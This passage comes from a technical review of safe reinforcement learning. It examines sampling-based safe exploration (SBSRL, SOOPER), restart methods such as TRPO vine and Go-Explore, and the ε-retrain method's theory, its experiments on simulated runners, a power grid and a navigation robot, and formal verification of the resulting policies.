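SOOPER's surcharge avoids having to search for the worst plausible model, but it can be larger than necessary and rule out safe policies. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw a finite number of possible dynamics at random and require the policy to be safe in all of them. Before each episode, their method, SBSRL, solves this problem:

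maximise the predicted return under the average model
subject to: cost in each sampled model ≤ d − Δ
and: total uncertainty along the route ≥ u

Here d is the cost limit, Δ is a safety margin and u is the least amount of uncertainty the agent must encounter. The agent runs the resulting policy, updates its Gaussian process and adjusts any sampled model that doesn't fit the new data. For example, if a sample gives the brakes on tiles a value of 1.1 and the brake test shows the true value is at least 1.6, SBSRL raises the sample to 1.6.

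The method relies on at least one sample being close to the real machine. A policy that is safe in every sample is safe in that one, and the margin Δ covers the difference between that sample and the real machine. Suppose the sampled brake values are 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.8. If we ignore the margin, the robot could stop in time with any of them, so SBSRL permits the shortcut immediately, even though values as low as 1 are still plausible. The shortcut is safe here because the true value is 2. If the true value had been 1.1, SBSRL would still have permitted the shortcut based on these samples, and the robot would have hit the wall.

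The guarantee therefore depends on drawing enough samples. If p is the probability that one sample is close enough, and δ is the acceptable probability that none is, the required number is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

With p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives about 300 samples. If p is one in a million, it gives about three million. A machine with more state variables has a lower p, because one sample has to match all of them at once.

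SBSRL replaces SOOPER's bonus with a requirement that the chosen policy encounter at least a minimum uncertainty u. Another trip over familiar carpet would involve too little uncertainty, so the robot would have to try something more informative, such as the brake test. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the requirement has no effect. If no safe policy can meet it, SBSRL stops exploring and selects the best known safe policy.

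### What SBSRL can and cannot find

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy SBSRL carries out has an expected cost within the limit. They also prove that the method finishes after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. Their assumptions resemble SOOPER's. The designer must know how far the real dynamics could differ from the initial model, and at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under all dynamics within that range.

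The final policy is nearly optimal only among policies the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. The slow brake test allows such a series because the robot can gradually raise its speed on the tiles. The ramp breaks the series, so the theorem does not guarantee that SBSRL will leave the carpet, however many episodes it runs. Vignola and colleagues describe the unreachable policies as a disconnected part of the safe set. They note that a smaller safety margin can sometimes connect the parts by letting the agent pass through policies closer to the limit.

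The Gaussian-process version of SBSRL achieved nearly optimal returns on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, and stayed within the cost limit in every episode. Each task was repeated five times. A variant that checked safety only in the average model violated the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

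These experiments used 30 samples, which is enough for the guarantee at δ = 5% only if roughly one sample in ten is close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can require many samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their main experiments also drew new random predictions at every step, which is faster than keeping the same sampled models but is not covered by the proof. In a direct comparison, both approaches had similar returns and no violations. The planner also enforced the limits with fixed penalties, so the results support sampling in general more than they confirm the exact theorem.

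For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. This version has no safety guarantee. They trained it on five simulated tasks, including a race car and a humanoid, with 25 runs per task, each starting from recorded data. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout training and earned more reward than the safe alternatives, including SOOPER. Several researchers worked on both SBSRL and SOOPER, so the comparison between them is not independent.

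The ensemble version of SBSRL also learned on the same kind of race car. It started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then practised for 75 episodes, with three repetitions. The cost limit allowed light contact with the tyres but not hard collisions. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a variant that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The test did not include SOOPER, so only the simulations compare the two methods directly.

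### The price of caution

Both methods need substantial knowledge before the agent takes its first step. To measure how much SOOPER's prior policy contributes to learning, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task. An agent that started with the prior policy learned the new task. An agent that kept this policy only as a backup and learned everything else from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes. Replacing the backup with a simple braking rule kept the agent within the limit but slowed its learning. A prior policy that already performs part of the task can therefore reduce how much caution slows learning, but it has to be available before learning begins.

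Cautious exploration can also require a lot of computation. The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data requires about eight times as much. Vignola and colleagues therefore switched to neural networks for the race car, giving up the guarantee. But the neural-network versions are practical to run. Each simulated SBSRL experiment took less than an hour and a half on one graphics processor, and SOOPER was not significantly slower than comparable methods that learn a model.

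Too much caution, like heavy penalties, can stop an agent from learning its task. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied a number that sets how cautious its agent is. Low values led to high costs and many violations during training, while a value of 10 often prevented the agent from learning to earn any reward. With a suitable setting, a simulated runner broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. SOOPER's results were less sensitive to its level of pessimism. More pessimism made its agent safer without a large loss of performance, although less pessimism still produced higher returns.

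Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, found a clearer loss in task performance. They trained a safety policy in simulation, then let it override a second policy that was learning to reach different positions. When a cart had to move to each position while balancing a pole, the protected agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an unprotected one. Some goals were so close to the edge of the track that the safety policy kept the cart away from them. On a simulated drone, the protected agent reached almost as many goals as the unprotected one, but its results varied more.

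The protected cart made at most 27 mistakes in half a million training steps, and in some runs it made none. A stricter threshold eliminated mistakes in every run, but the agent then reached very few goals. The number of mistakes also depended on which of four safety policies was used. With the best one, the cart made none in three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in one run. Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, which suggests that it took control too late. In a typical failure, the safety policy's risk estimates differed widely from one another beforehand, so Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using such differences as an earlier warning.

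SOOPER and SBSRL also assume that the machine returns to a starting state after each episode. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice. Someone can carry a model car back to its starting line, but an operator cannot reset a power grid while it serves customers.

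## Restarting training where the agent went wrong

A simulator can instantly return a power grid to an earlier state, so designers can choose where each training episode begins. The restart distribution gives the probability of each starting state, and a common choice makes them all equally likely.

When every starting point is equally likely, an agent can get little practice at what it does worst. Suppose most of a robot's collisions happen in one narrow doorway, and 4% of its ordinary episodes lead through that doorway. In 1,000 episodes, the robot attempts the doorway 40 times. If the designer starts half of the episodes just in front of the doorway, the robot attempts it 500 times in those episodes and 20 times in the others. The total amount of training stays the same, but the robot gets half as many ordinary episodes in the rest of the building.

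### Restarts for higher return

Researchers first changed the restart distribution to raise return, not to enforce safety preferences. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford analysed agents that begin from a chosen distribution of starting states instead of the task's own, so that they also gather data in states their current policy rarely reaches. Marzari and colleagues cite this work to warn that a poor choice of distribution can trap an agent in a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy even though better ones exist.

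*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced two versions of TRPO. One of them, called vine, uses restarts to measure more precisely how good each action is, while the ordinary version needs no special restarts. In vine, the agent first runs its policy as usual. The simulator then returns it to some of the states it visited, and from each of these the agent tries several actions, continuing for a short time after each one. All the attempts from one state use the same random numbers for noise. If a robot's wheels slip on one attempt, they slip in the same way on the next, so a difference in reward is more likely to come from the actions.

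Vine gives much less noisy estimates but needs far more simulation. Trying four actions in each of 100 states, for example, takes 400 extra runs for a single policy update. The extra simulation did not reliably improve performance. Both versions solved every simulated balancing and locomotion task, and in seven Atari games vine scored higher in two, lower in four and the same in one. Schulman and colleagues trained each version only once per game, so some of these differences may be due to chance. When Marzari and colleagues tried vine, it performed about as well as ordinary TRPO but learned less from each interaction.

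Restarts helped more in Go-Explore, a method that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019. It stores promising states and returns to them to explore further. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) report that Go-Explore beat the best agents trained without resets by a wide margin in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration. Nobody had closed the gap when they wrote.

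Mhammedi and colleagues also proved that resets allow an agent to learn some problems efficiently under weaker assumptions. One reason is that the agent can repeat an action in the same state. Suppose an action yields 0 or 10 points with equal probability, so its true value is 5. An agent that tries it once sees a result 5 points from the true value and cannot tell whether its estimate is wrong or the result was luck. In a large environment, the same state may never occur again without a reset. With resets, the agent can try the action 50 times and compare its estimate with the average result. The algorithm that uses this idea takes too much computation to be practical, so the researchers also developed a faster one that needs stronger assumptions. Both algorithms produce policies that run without resets after training.

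According to Mhammedi and colleagues, the hardest part is choosing which states to revisit. An agent has to explore to find out which states are informative, but it cannot explore efficiently until it knows which ones are. A designer who wants to enforce a safety preference can start with the states where violations occur, because the agent handles those states badly.

### From a violation to a new starting point

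ε-retrain, the method in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, uses violations in this way. It runs alongside a standard learning algorithm such as TRPO or PPO and adds four steps:

1. When the cost signal reports a violation, the method looks up the state one step earlier.
2. It widens each number in that state into an interval of width ω. The resulting set of intervals is a retrain area.
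3. It compares the new area with those it has stored. If one of them is within a distance β on every number, the method merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new area separately.
4. When the episode ends, the method picks a stored area at random with probability ε, and the next episode starts from a state inside it. With probability 1 − ε, the episode starts in the ordinary way.

ε-retrain supplements methods that penalize or limit violations, because the restarts themselves give the agent no signal that a violation is bad. In the experiments, each violation also reduced the reward slightly or counted towards a cost limit.

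Suppose a robot's state consists of three distance readings on a scale from 0 to 1, and ω is 0.02. Just before a collision, the readings are 0.05 ahead, 0.40 to the left and 0.90 to the right. If each interval is centred on its reading, the retrain area is

ahead [0.04, 0.06], left [0.39, 0.41], right [0.89, 0.91]

A second collision follows readings of 0.07, 0.42 and 0.89, which give the intervals [0.06, 0.08], [0.41, 0.43] and [0.88, 0.90]. The distance between two intervals is the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends. Here the distances are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. With β = 0.03, all three are small enough, so the areas merge. The merged area runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end of each pair:

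ahead [0.04, 0.08], left [0.39, 0.43], right [0.88, 0.91]

A third collision follows readings of 0.05, 0.46 and 0.90. The readings ahead and to the right are close to the merged area, but the left interval, [0.45, 0.47], is 0.06 away. One mismatch prevents a merge, so the method stores a second area.

### What merging does

Merging keeps the list of areas short and evens out the agent's practice. Suppose a robot hits a table 90 times and a door frame 10 times. If the method stored every collision separately, 90% of retraining runs would start at the table. If it merges each group of collisions into one area, the robot starts equally often at both. The stored area doesn't include how often or how hard the robot crashed there, so a light touch counts as much as a damaging impact.

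An area can include many violations without growing indefinitely. Each violation starts as an interval of width ω and merges only if both its ends are within β of the stored interval, so no merged interval can become wider than ω + β. With the wheeled robot's settings, the maximum width is 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055.

However, merging may be rarer than the three-reading example suggests. The wheeled robot's state has 22 numbers, including the goal's position, and all of them have to match. Two collisions with the same table on the way to different goals can therefore produce separate areas.

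The stored areas share the retrain starts, so each area gets fewer as the number of areas grows. In the doorway example with ε = 0.5, suppose the doorway is one of ten stored areas. In 1,000 episodes, the robot starts there 50 times and passes through in 20 of the ordinary episodes, which makes 70 attempts, compared with 40 without retraining. If the doorway is one of 500 areas, the robot starts there only once, for a total of 21 attempts, which is fewer than without retraining unless some of the other 499 areas also lead to the doorway.

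### How much retraining

The probability ε starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to a minimum. Marzari and colleagues chose the settings by searching over a few candidates for each:

| Setting | Values tried | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Initial width of an area, ω | 0, 0.01, 0.025 | 0 for the grid, 0.01 for the runners, 0.025 for the wheeled robot |
| Merging distance, β | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.03 |
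| Maximum number of areas | 250, 500, 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of training over which ε falls | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum ε | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward penalty for a violation | 0, 0.1, 0.25 | 0.1 |

With these values, almost every episode early in training begins in a retrain area once the first violation has occurred. ε falls to about 0.67 halfway through training and to 0.5 after three quarters of it, then stays there. Its average over all of training is about 0.69.

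The search selected the largest value tested for both the minimum and the length of the decline, so even more retraining might have worked better on these tasks.

The designers chose the widths based on what they knew about each system. For the wheeled robot, ω matches the precision of the simulated laser sensor, and a position a few centimetres from a collision is probably dangerous too. In a power grid, a small change in one number can turn an overloaded state into a harmless one or the reverse, so Marzari and colleagues set ω to zero and stored the exact state of the violation.

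### The bound on policy improvement

The theory behind ε-retrain extends a result about TRPO. That result relies on the advantage of an action, which is the extra return the agent gets by taking that action once instead of acting as usual. A new policy's return equals the old policy's return plus the discounted sum of the advantages, measured against the old policy, of the actions taken under the new one. This is hard to calculate before an update because the new policy may visit different states, so TRPO uses the states that the old policy visited. This approximation, called the surrogate objective, is accurate as long as the two policies behave similarly.

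Schulman and colleagues prove that

|true return − surrogate| ≤ 4α²γk / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and k is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. α measures how much the two policies differ in the state where they differ most. If a policy used to turn left or right with 50% probability each and now turns left with 51%, the difference in that state is 0.01. When the surrogate predicts a gain larger than the bound, the true return must rise. An algorithm that only makes such updates never lowers the true return, which researchers call monotonic improvement.

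With ε-retrain, a share ε of episodes starts in retrain areas, so both the true return and the surrogate become weighted averages over the two kinds of start. Marzari and colleagues prove that the gap between these averages is at most

4α²γ[k(1 − ε) + k′ε] / (1 − γ)²

where k′ is the size of the largest advantage in episodes that start in a retrain area. The proof applies the TRPO bound to each kind of start separately. This is possible because α covers the difference between the policies in every state, so it makes no difference where an episode begins. And since k is the largest advantage anywhere, k′ cannot exceed it.

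With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and k = 1, the TRPO bound is 4 × 0.0001 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 3.96. If k′ is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the bracketed term is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the bound falls to 2.77.

### How much a tighter bound helps

A smaller bound means the surrogate is more accurate, but in this example the bound is still too large to guarantee any improvement. When two policies differ by α, the surrogate can predict a gain of at most 2αk/(1 − γ), which is 2 points here, well below the original bound of 3.96. With the mixed restarts, this maximum shrinks in the same proportion as the bound, to 1.4 points, provided k′ also limits the advantages in the surrogate. The guarantee applies only if α is below about 0.005, with or without retraining.

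k′ is also probably seldom as low as 0.4. Just in front of an obstacle, steering away and driving on have very different consequences, so advantages there are probably large. An episode that starts near an obstacle can also continue into the rest of the building, so k′ is below k only if the largest advantages occur in states that such an episode never reaches. If k′ equals k, the bound returns to 3.96. For the worst case, Marzari and colleagues claim only the same guarantee as TRPO's.

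Anyone who applies the bound should take the constants from Schulman and colleagues. They also state it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two policies differ, which is never smaller than α². In this form, the possible error is C times the largest KL divergence in any state, with

C = 4γk / (1 − γ)²

The ε-retrain paper prints the denominator as 1 − γ². For γ = 0.99 and k = 1, this gives a constant of about 199 instead of the correct 39,600. The error is probably a slip, since the paper's lemma has the correct denominator. The paper also defines α as the KL divergence itself. At a KL divergence of 0.01, the inequality allows an α of up to 0.1, so squaring the divergence instead of α could understate the bound by a factor of 100.

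### Theory and practical training

Practical algorithms take far larger steps than the guarantee allows. Marzari and colleagues trained with a target KL divergence of 0.01. If the largest advantage is 1 and the divergence reaches 0.01 in some state, the surrogate could be wrong by up to 396 points. Schulman and colleagues had already found that following the theory exactly would make the steps very small. Practical TRPO therefore replaces the penalty on divergence with a fixed limit, applies that limit to the average divergence instead of the largest, and uses estimated advantages.

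*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) narrowed this gap with a bound that uses the average divergence. This limits how much return a TRPO update can lose, but does not guarantee that no update loses any. Marzari and colleagues note that the theory behind the improvement bound does not hold for most practical deep learning algorithms of this kind. The improvement bound therefore gives reason to expect that mixed restarts do not make TRPO's approximation worse, but it does not guarantee that any of their agents improved steadily.

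### Higher return from which starts?

Even an algorithm that satisfied every assumption would be guaranteed to improve only the average return over the two kinds of start. Suppose an update raises the return for starts in retrain areas from 40 to 50 but lowers it for ordinary starts from 100 to 97. With ε = 0.5, the average rises from 70 to 73.5, which is an improvement in the theorem's sense. But a robot that always starts in the ordinary way after deployment would perform worse than before the update.

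This conflict arises while training is incomplete, or when the network is too small to do well in every state. It would disappear if the agent learned perfectly, because a policy that chooses the best action in every state is best wherever the agent starts.

The average also changes during training, because each new violation can add an area and ε falls over time. In the example, the updated policy has an average return of 73.5 at ε = 0.5 but 78.2 at ε = 0.4, although its behaviour is the same in both cases. A guarantee that each update improves the current average therefore does not ensure steady improvement on any single measure.

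### Return is not adherence

The theorem also guarantees improvement in return, not fewer violations. With a penalty of only 0.1 per violation, the runner from the speeding example still gains 1.9 points for each second above the limit, so an update can improve its return by making it speed more often.

Restarts cannot correct a penalty that is too small, because they do not change which policy earns the most reward. They only affect what the agent learns first and how well it learns it. If retraining makes a running robot obey a speed limit that the penalty alone would not enforce, the agent has probably stopped short of the highest-scoring policy. The designer may want that result, but it depends on when training stops, and a longer run might undo it.

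A robot that loses time in every collision has no such problem, because its highest-scoring policy already avoids them.

A Lagrangian method eventually gives the runner an incentive to comply. But each change in the penalty weight changes the objective, and the theorem does not cover an objective that changes between updates. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that their theory refers to the main reward, and say this is why they also use formal verification to check how well the finished robot policies avoid collisions.

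### Does ε have to reach zero?

Marzari and colleagues argue that a decaying ε preserves the long-run convergence of the underlying algorithm. Their proof ends by noting that ε falls towards zero, which prevents the agent from getting stuck with a poor restart distribution. If ε did reach zero, the agent would finish training on ordinary starts, and the earlier retraining would have affected only the course of its training.

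The experiments used a minimum probability of 0.5 for starting in a retrain area, so even the last episodes began there about half the time. A policy-based method such as TRPO can then at best settle on a policy that suits the mixture of retrain-area and ordinary starts. How much this matters depends on how similar the two kinds of start are. A robot that is often close to obstacles anyway loses little by starting there, but a grid agent that begins half its episodes in an overloaded network may see far more emergencies than it would in normal operation.

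A 2026 extension of the theory, which still uses a decaying ε, also covers value-based methods such as Q-learning, which choose actions by their estimated value. It shows that ε-retrain preserves the convergence of these methods without additional assumptions.

We can expect this when an agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, because the value of braking in front of a table depends on what happens next, not on how the robot got there. Restarts change how often the agent updates each estimate but not the value it should reach. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, it can reach the correct values even if ε never falls to zero. A neural network does not keep its estimates separate, so more practice in one region can make its predictions worse in another. We therefore cannot infer how a deep network will behave from the convergence of tabular Q-learning.

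### Simulators and cost signals

ε-retrain can train only on a system that someone can return to a chosen state, which in practice means a simulator. Ordinary TRPO has no such requirement and can run directly on a physical machine. Nobody would want to repeat ε-retrain's starts on real equipment in any case, since the method deliberately takes the agent back to the edge of a violation, whereas cautious exploration tries to keep it away from there. The finished policy does not need resets, so designers can still transfer it to a real machine.

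The simulator also has to find a complete situation that matches the retrain area. The wheeled robot's 22 numbers describe what it senses, but they do not determine where it is in the building or where every obstacle stands. Drawing each number separately from its interval could also produce a combination that no real position would give. To account for this, the description of ε-retrain lets the simulator restore a configuration similar to the one that led to the violation.

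The other requirement is a cost signal that registers each violation as it happens. Marzari and colleagues point out that researchers in safe reinforcement learning commonly assume one. This requirement excludes preferences that a designer can express only through demonstrations or comparisons, unless a learned classifier supplies the signal. A false alarm from such a classifier would lower the reward once and also create a retrain area, which would send the agent back to practise a situation that was never dangerous.

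A correct signal can still come too late to be useful. ε-retrain restarts the agent one step before the violation, which suits a wheeled robot whose actions set its speed directly. The heavier robot from the discussion of filters needs a metre to stop from 2 metres per second. At ten steps per second, it is at most 0.2 metres from the wall one step before the collision. If the simulator restores its speed as well as its position, the robot will hit the wall whatever it does, and will learn from the restart only that the situation is bad. To practise braking in time, it would have to start at least five steps before the collision.

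## What the ε-retrain experiments found

Marzari and colleagues tried ε-retrain on four simulated tasks. In two of them, a robot from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark earns reward for running forward. The robots are Hopper, which has one leg and three joints, and HalfCheetah, which has two legs and six joints. The other two tasks use the six-bus power network and the wheeled robot that drives to goals among obstacles.

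| Task | Preference | Numbers in the state | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Run no faster than 0.7402 m/s | 12 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | Run no faster than 3.2096 m/s | 18 | 25 |
| Power network | Stay within the operating limits | 18 | 350 |
| Navigation | Avoid collisions | 22 | 20 |

The cost signal is 1 for each step with a violation, so the wheeled robot may spend up to 20 steps of its 500-step episode in collision. The runners' limit of 25 is common in the field. For the power network, the researchers based the limit on the performance of agents that had no limit.

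The experiments used TRPO, PPO and the Lagrangian version of each, both with and without ε-retrain. Each of these eight methods had 50 runs on each of four tasks, for a total of 1,600 runs. Only the Lagrangian agents had to meet the cost limits. The others just lost 0.1 points of reward for each violation, whether or not they used ε-retrain.

Earlier work on such algorithms typically used 3 to 10 runs per method. The precision of an average grows with the square root of the number of runs, so an average over 50 runs is about 3.2 times as precise as an average over five. A few lucky runs are therefore unlikely to explain the main differences. The comparison may still favour ε-retrain slightly, because ε-retrain has several settings of its own that the researchers could tune.

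### Training time above the cost limit

For the Lagrangian agents, Marzari and colleagues report the average fraction of training steps in which the agents violated their constraints. Lower is better.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power network | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.04 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
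| TRPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These figures probably don't count single violations. If a HalfCheetah agent had never exceeded its speed limit, ε-retrain would have stored no retrain areas and would have trained the agent the same way as the plain method, which scored 0.33 or 0.17. Also, if the navigation figure of 0.64 counted single violations, the robot would have spent an average of 320 of its 500 steps in collision over all of training, although it finished within a limit of 20.

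More plausibly, the table gives the share of training during which the average cost per episode was above the limit. If so, an agent could score zero while speeding for up to 25 steps in every episode. The score also wouldn't show how far an agent exceeded the limit. An agent that exceeded it slightly for half of training would get the same score as one that exceeded it tenfold for just as long.

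### Hopper and HalfCheetah

Without a cost limit, ε-retrain made both runners keep to their speed limits much more often. They earned much less reward than runners trained with plain TRPO and PPO because the reward is proportional to speed.

The penalty of 0.1 was evidently too small to prevent this. Suppose a runner earns one point per step for each metre per second of speed. At the HalfCheetah limit of 3.21 metres per second, it earns 3.21 points per step. At 3.26 metres per second it earns less, 3.16 after the penalty, but at 5 metres per second it earns 4.90.

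The agents with ε-retrain had the same reward and penalty but slowed down, possibly because of where their episodes began. A retrain area contains states from one step before a violation, when the runner is probably just below the speed limit. From there, a small increase in speed adds more penalty than reward, and the agent would have to run much faster before the added reward exceeded the penalty. An agent that practises mostly in such states may settle just below the limit and never discover the higher reward. Marzari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

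If "without sacrificing performance" means equal return, ε-retrain failed on both tasks. If it means that the robot still runs at a permitted speed, whether ε-retrain succeeded depends on how close to the limit the robot ran. In the example, a runner that earns 3.2 points per step has lost only what the rule requires, while one that earns 2 is slower than necessary, and both can have a low cost.

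The researchers argue that ε-retrain generally achieved the best trade-off between reward and cost. For the runners, that judgement depends on how much one values reward relative to cost, because the plain agents had more of both.

The results were clearer with cost limits. On Hopper, ε-retrain reduced the share of training spent in violation from 0.57 to 0.04 with PPO and from 0.51 to 0.25 with TRPO. On HalfCheetah, it reduced the share to zero with both algorithms. Every method met its limit by the end of training, but agents trained with ε-retrain met it sooner.

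The plain Lagrangian agents started at a disadvantage because their multiplier began at 0.001. As in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, this gave them almost no incentive to slow down until the multiplier had grown.

At the end of training, the plain Lagrangian agents had higher returns. Marzari and colleagues suggest that these agents learned better behaviour because violating the constraints let them explore more. They conclude that ε-retrain suits settings where an agent must satisfy its constraints during training, and that plain Lagrangian methods are better when only final performance matters.

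The first half of this advice is hard to apply because ε-retrain needs a simulator, where a runner that breaks its speed limit does no harm. The figures for Hopper and HalfCheetah are still a useful measure of how quickly an agent learns to comply, but they give little support for using the method on a machine that must be safe while it learns.

The lower final return may also have another cause. The Lagrange multiplier responds to the average cost over all training episodes, and at least half of them can begin in a retrain area. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 from an ordinary start and 40 from a retrain area. With ε at 0.5, the average is 25, which is the limit. An agent trained without ε-retrain can reach a cost of 25 in its ordinary episodes and earn more reward by moving faster. The agent with ε-retrain has to be more cautious than the designer asked, because it must make up for the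 harder starts.

If this is what happened, some of the lost return comes from how the method measures cost and has little to do with exploration. A designer could avoid the problem by updating the multiplier only from ordinary episodes.

### The power network

The power grid agent's reward already includes heavy penalties for breaching line and voltage limits, so a safer agent usually gets more reward. A running robot, however, gets more reward by breaking its safety rule.

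Marzari and colleagues report that, without a cost limit, ε-retrain made the grid agents "notably safer and more sample efficient". In the paper's chart of final reward against final cost, the agents with ε-retrain also had the best trade-off. This is good evidence that ε-retrain can improve safety without reducing performance on such a task. It also suggests that the agents without ε-retrain were well below the Pareto frontier.

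For agents trained with a cost limit, ε-retrain raised the share of training spent in violation from 0.44 to 0.59 for PPO and from 0.58 to 0.79 for TRPO. The researchers attribute the increase to retraining the agents while the grid was unstable. They report that these agents eventually learned to manage the grid effectively, while the plain Lagrangian agents failed to solve the problem efficiently. Every method eventually met the limit, so the advantage of ε-retrain must lie mainly in the final reward.

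Harder starts can raise the figures even if the agent's behaviour does not change. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 when an episode begins normally and 500 when it begins in an overloaded network. Its average cost is 100 + 400ε, which is below the limit of 350 only once ε falls below 0.625. With the schedule used in the experiments, that happens 56% of the way through training. The policy would therefore count as violating its constraint for more than half of training, although it would never violate it without ε-retrain.

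We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether the agents trained with ε-retrain ran the grid worse in ordinary conditions. Finding out would require pausing training at intervals and testing the agents from ordinary starts only. The final results have the same problem, because about half of the episodes still began in retrain areas at the end of training. If the reported averages include those episodes, they may understate how well the agents would do in normal operation.

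The cost limit is also a poor measure of whether the finished agents were safe enough for a real grid. At fifteen minutes per step, 350 violations add up to 87.5 hours of simulated operation. The preference also covers energy losses, but the researchers say that the cost signal responds to violations of the operating limits. If the signal also responds to energy losses, some of the 350 steps are unavoidable. If it responds only to overloaded lines and voltages outside their band, the limit permits more than three days of these violations per episode, which no operator would accept. The researchers derived the limit from the performance of earlier agents, so it makes sense as a target that the algorithms could reach.

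The discount factor may have made the task harder for every method. Marzari and colleagues used 0.99, the highest of the three values they tried, while Henry and Ernst designed the task with 0.995. A reward one day ahead keeps 38% of its value at 0.99 and 62% at 0.995. All eight methods used 0.99, so the comparison between them is fair, but the lower value gave the agents less incentive to store energy in the battery hours before using it.

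### Navigation

A collision delays the wheeled robot, so safety and task performance largely align here too. With ε-retrain, PPO agents collided significantly less and had a significantly higher return.

With TRPO, by contrast, ε-retrain improved the robot's task performance, measured by return, but not its final safety. Agents ended training with about the same number of collisions with or without ε-retrain, and the chart of final results shows slightly fewer for plain TRPO.

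According to Marzari and colleagues, the agents with ε-retrain performed the task better because they learned to avoid collisions earlier and could spend more of their training learning to reach goals. If they are right, plain TRPO might catch up in a longer run, but ε-retrain would still help a designer with a limited training budget.

Adding a cost limit changed little. The share of training spent in violation fell from 0.46 to 0.44 for PPO and from 0.64 to 0.56 for TRPO, and the researchers describe the costs as comparable. The agents with ε-retrain again navigated better and earned more reward. Because this held with and without a cost limit, navigation gives the clearest support of the four tasks for the claim that a safety preference need not reduce performance.

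It is less clear whether the robot had to restart near its own violations to gain this benefit. Starting beside an obstacle also gives it more practice at steering through narrow spaces. None of the eight methods restarted the same share of episodes from other states the agent had visited, such as states chosen at random. Without that comparison, we cannot separate the value of returning to violations from the value of more varied or more difficult starts. The trial of vine TRPO is a poor substitute because vine also needs extra simulation for each update.

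### Proving what a network will do

Counting collisions in a simulator shows a robot's behavior only in the situations it encounters. Marzari and colleagues also used formal verification, which checks whether a network's output meets a condition for every input in a region. The designer specifies both the region and the condition.

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a network receives one number x, the position of an obstacle in the robot's view, where 0 is far left, 0.5 is straight ahead and 1 is far right. It has two hidden units and calculates a speed from them:

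h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)
speed = h₁ + h₂

The robot stops for an obstacle straight ahead and drives at a speed of 1 when the obstacle is at either edge of its view. The designer might want to know whether the speed ever exceeds 0.75.

The software passes the whole interval through the network one layer at a time. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so the software calculates that their sum is between 0 and 2. The real maximum is 1, because one of the two units is always zero, but the calculation assumes both can reach their maximum together. The resulting interval is too wide, which never makes the software miss a violation but can leave it unable to reach a verdict.

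The remedy is to cut the input interval into pieces and repeat the calculation for each one:

| Range of x | Calculated speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | Safe |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Safe |
| 0 to 0.125 | 0.75 to 1 | Violation |

The right half of the view gives the same results in reverse, so the network breaks the rule in two pieces, each 0.125 wide, which together make up 25% of all inputs.

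Traditional verification checks only whether at least one violation exists, so here it would stop at the first. The tool used in the ε-retrain experiments, which Marzari and three colleagues had published in 2023, measures what share of the region violates the condition. This is more informative for comparing two imperfect networks, since both would fail a yes-or-no test. It also takes more computation. The wheeled robot's state has 22 numbers, so cutting each interval in half once produces about 4.2 million pieces.

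### Verified violation rates

Marzari and colleagues verified only the navigation policies, because the retrain areas are easy to see on a map. They chose three areas that the agents with ε-retrain had collected. For each area, they calculated the lowest forward and turning speeds that would cause a collision, and the tool measured how much of the area led the network to choose such speeds. The table gives the averages over all runs at the end of training.

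| Method | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% | 0.017% | 0.59% |
| PPO with ε-retrain | 0.007% | 0.011% | 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% | 0.69% | 0.8% |
| TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.014% | 0.67% | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.013% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.006% | 0% | 0.012% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.00005% | 0.012% | 0.58% |
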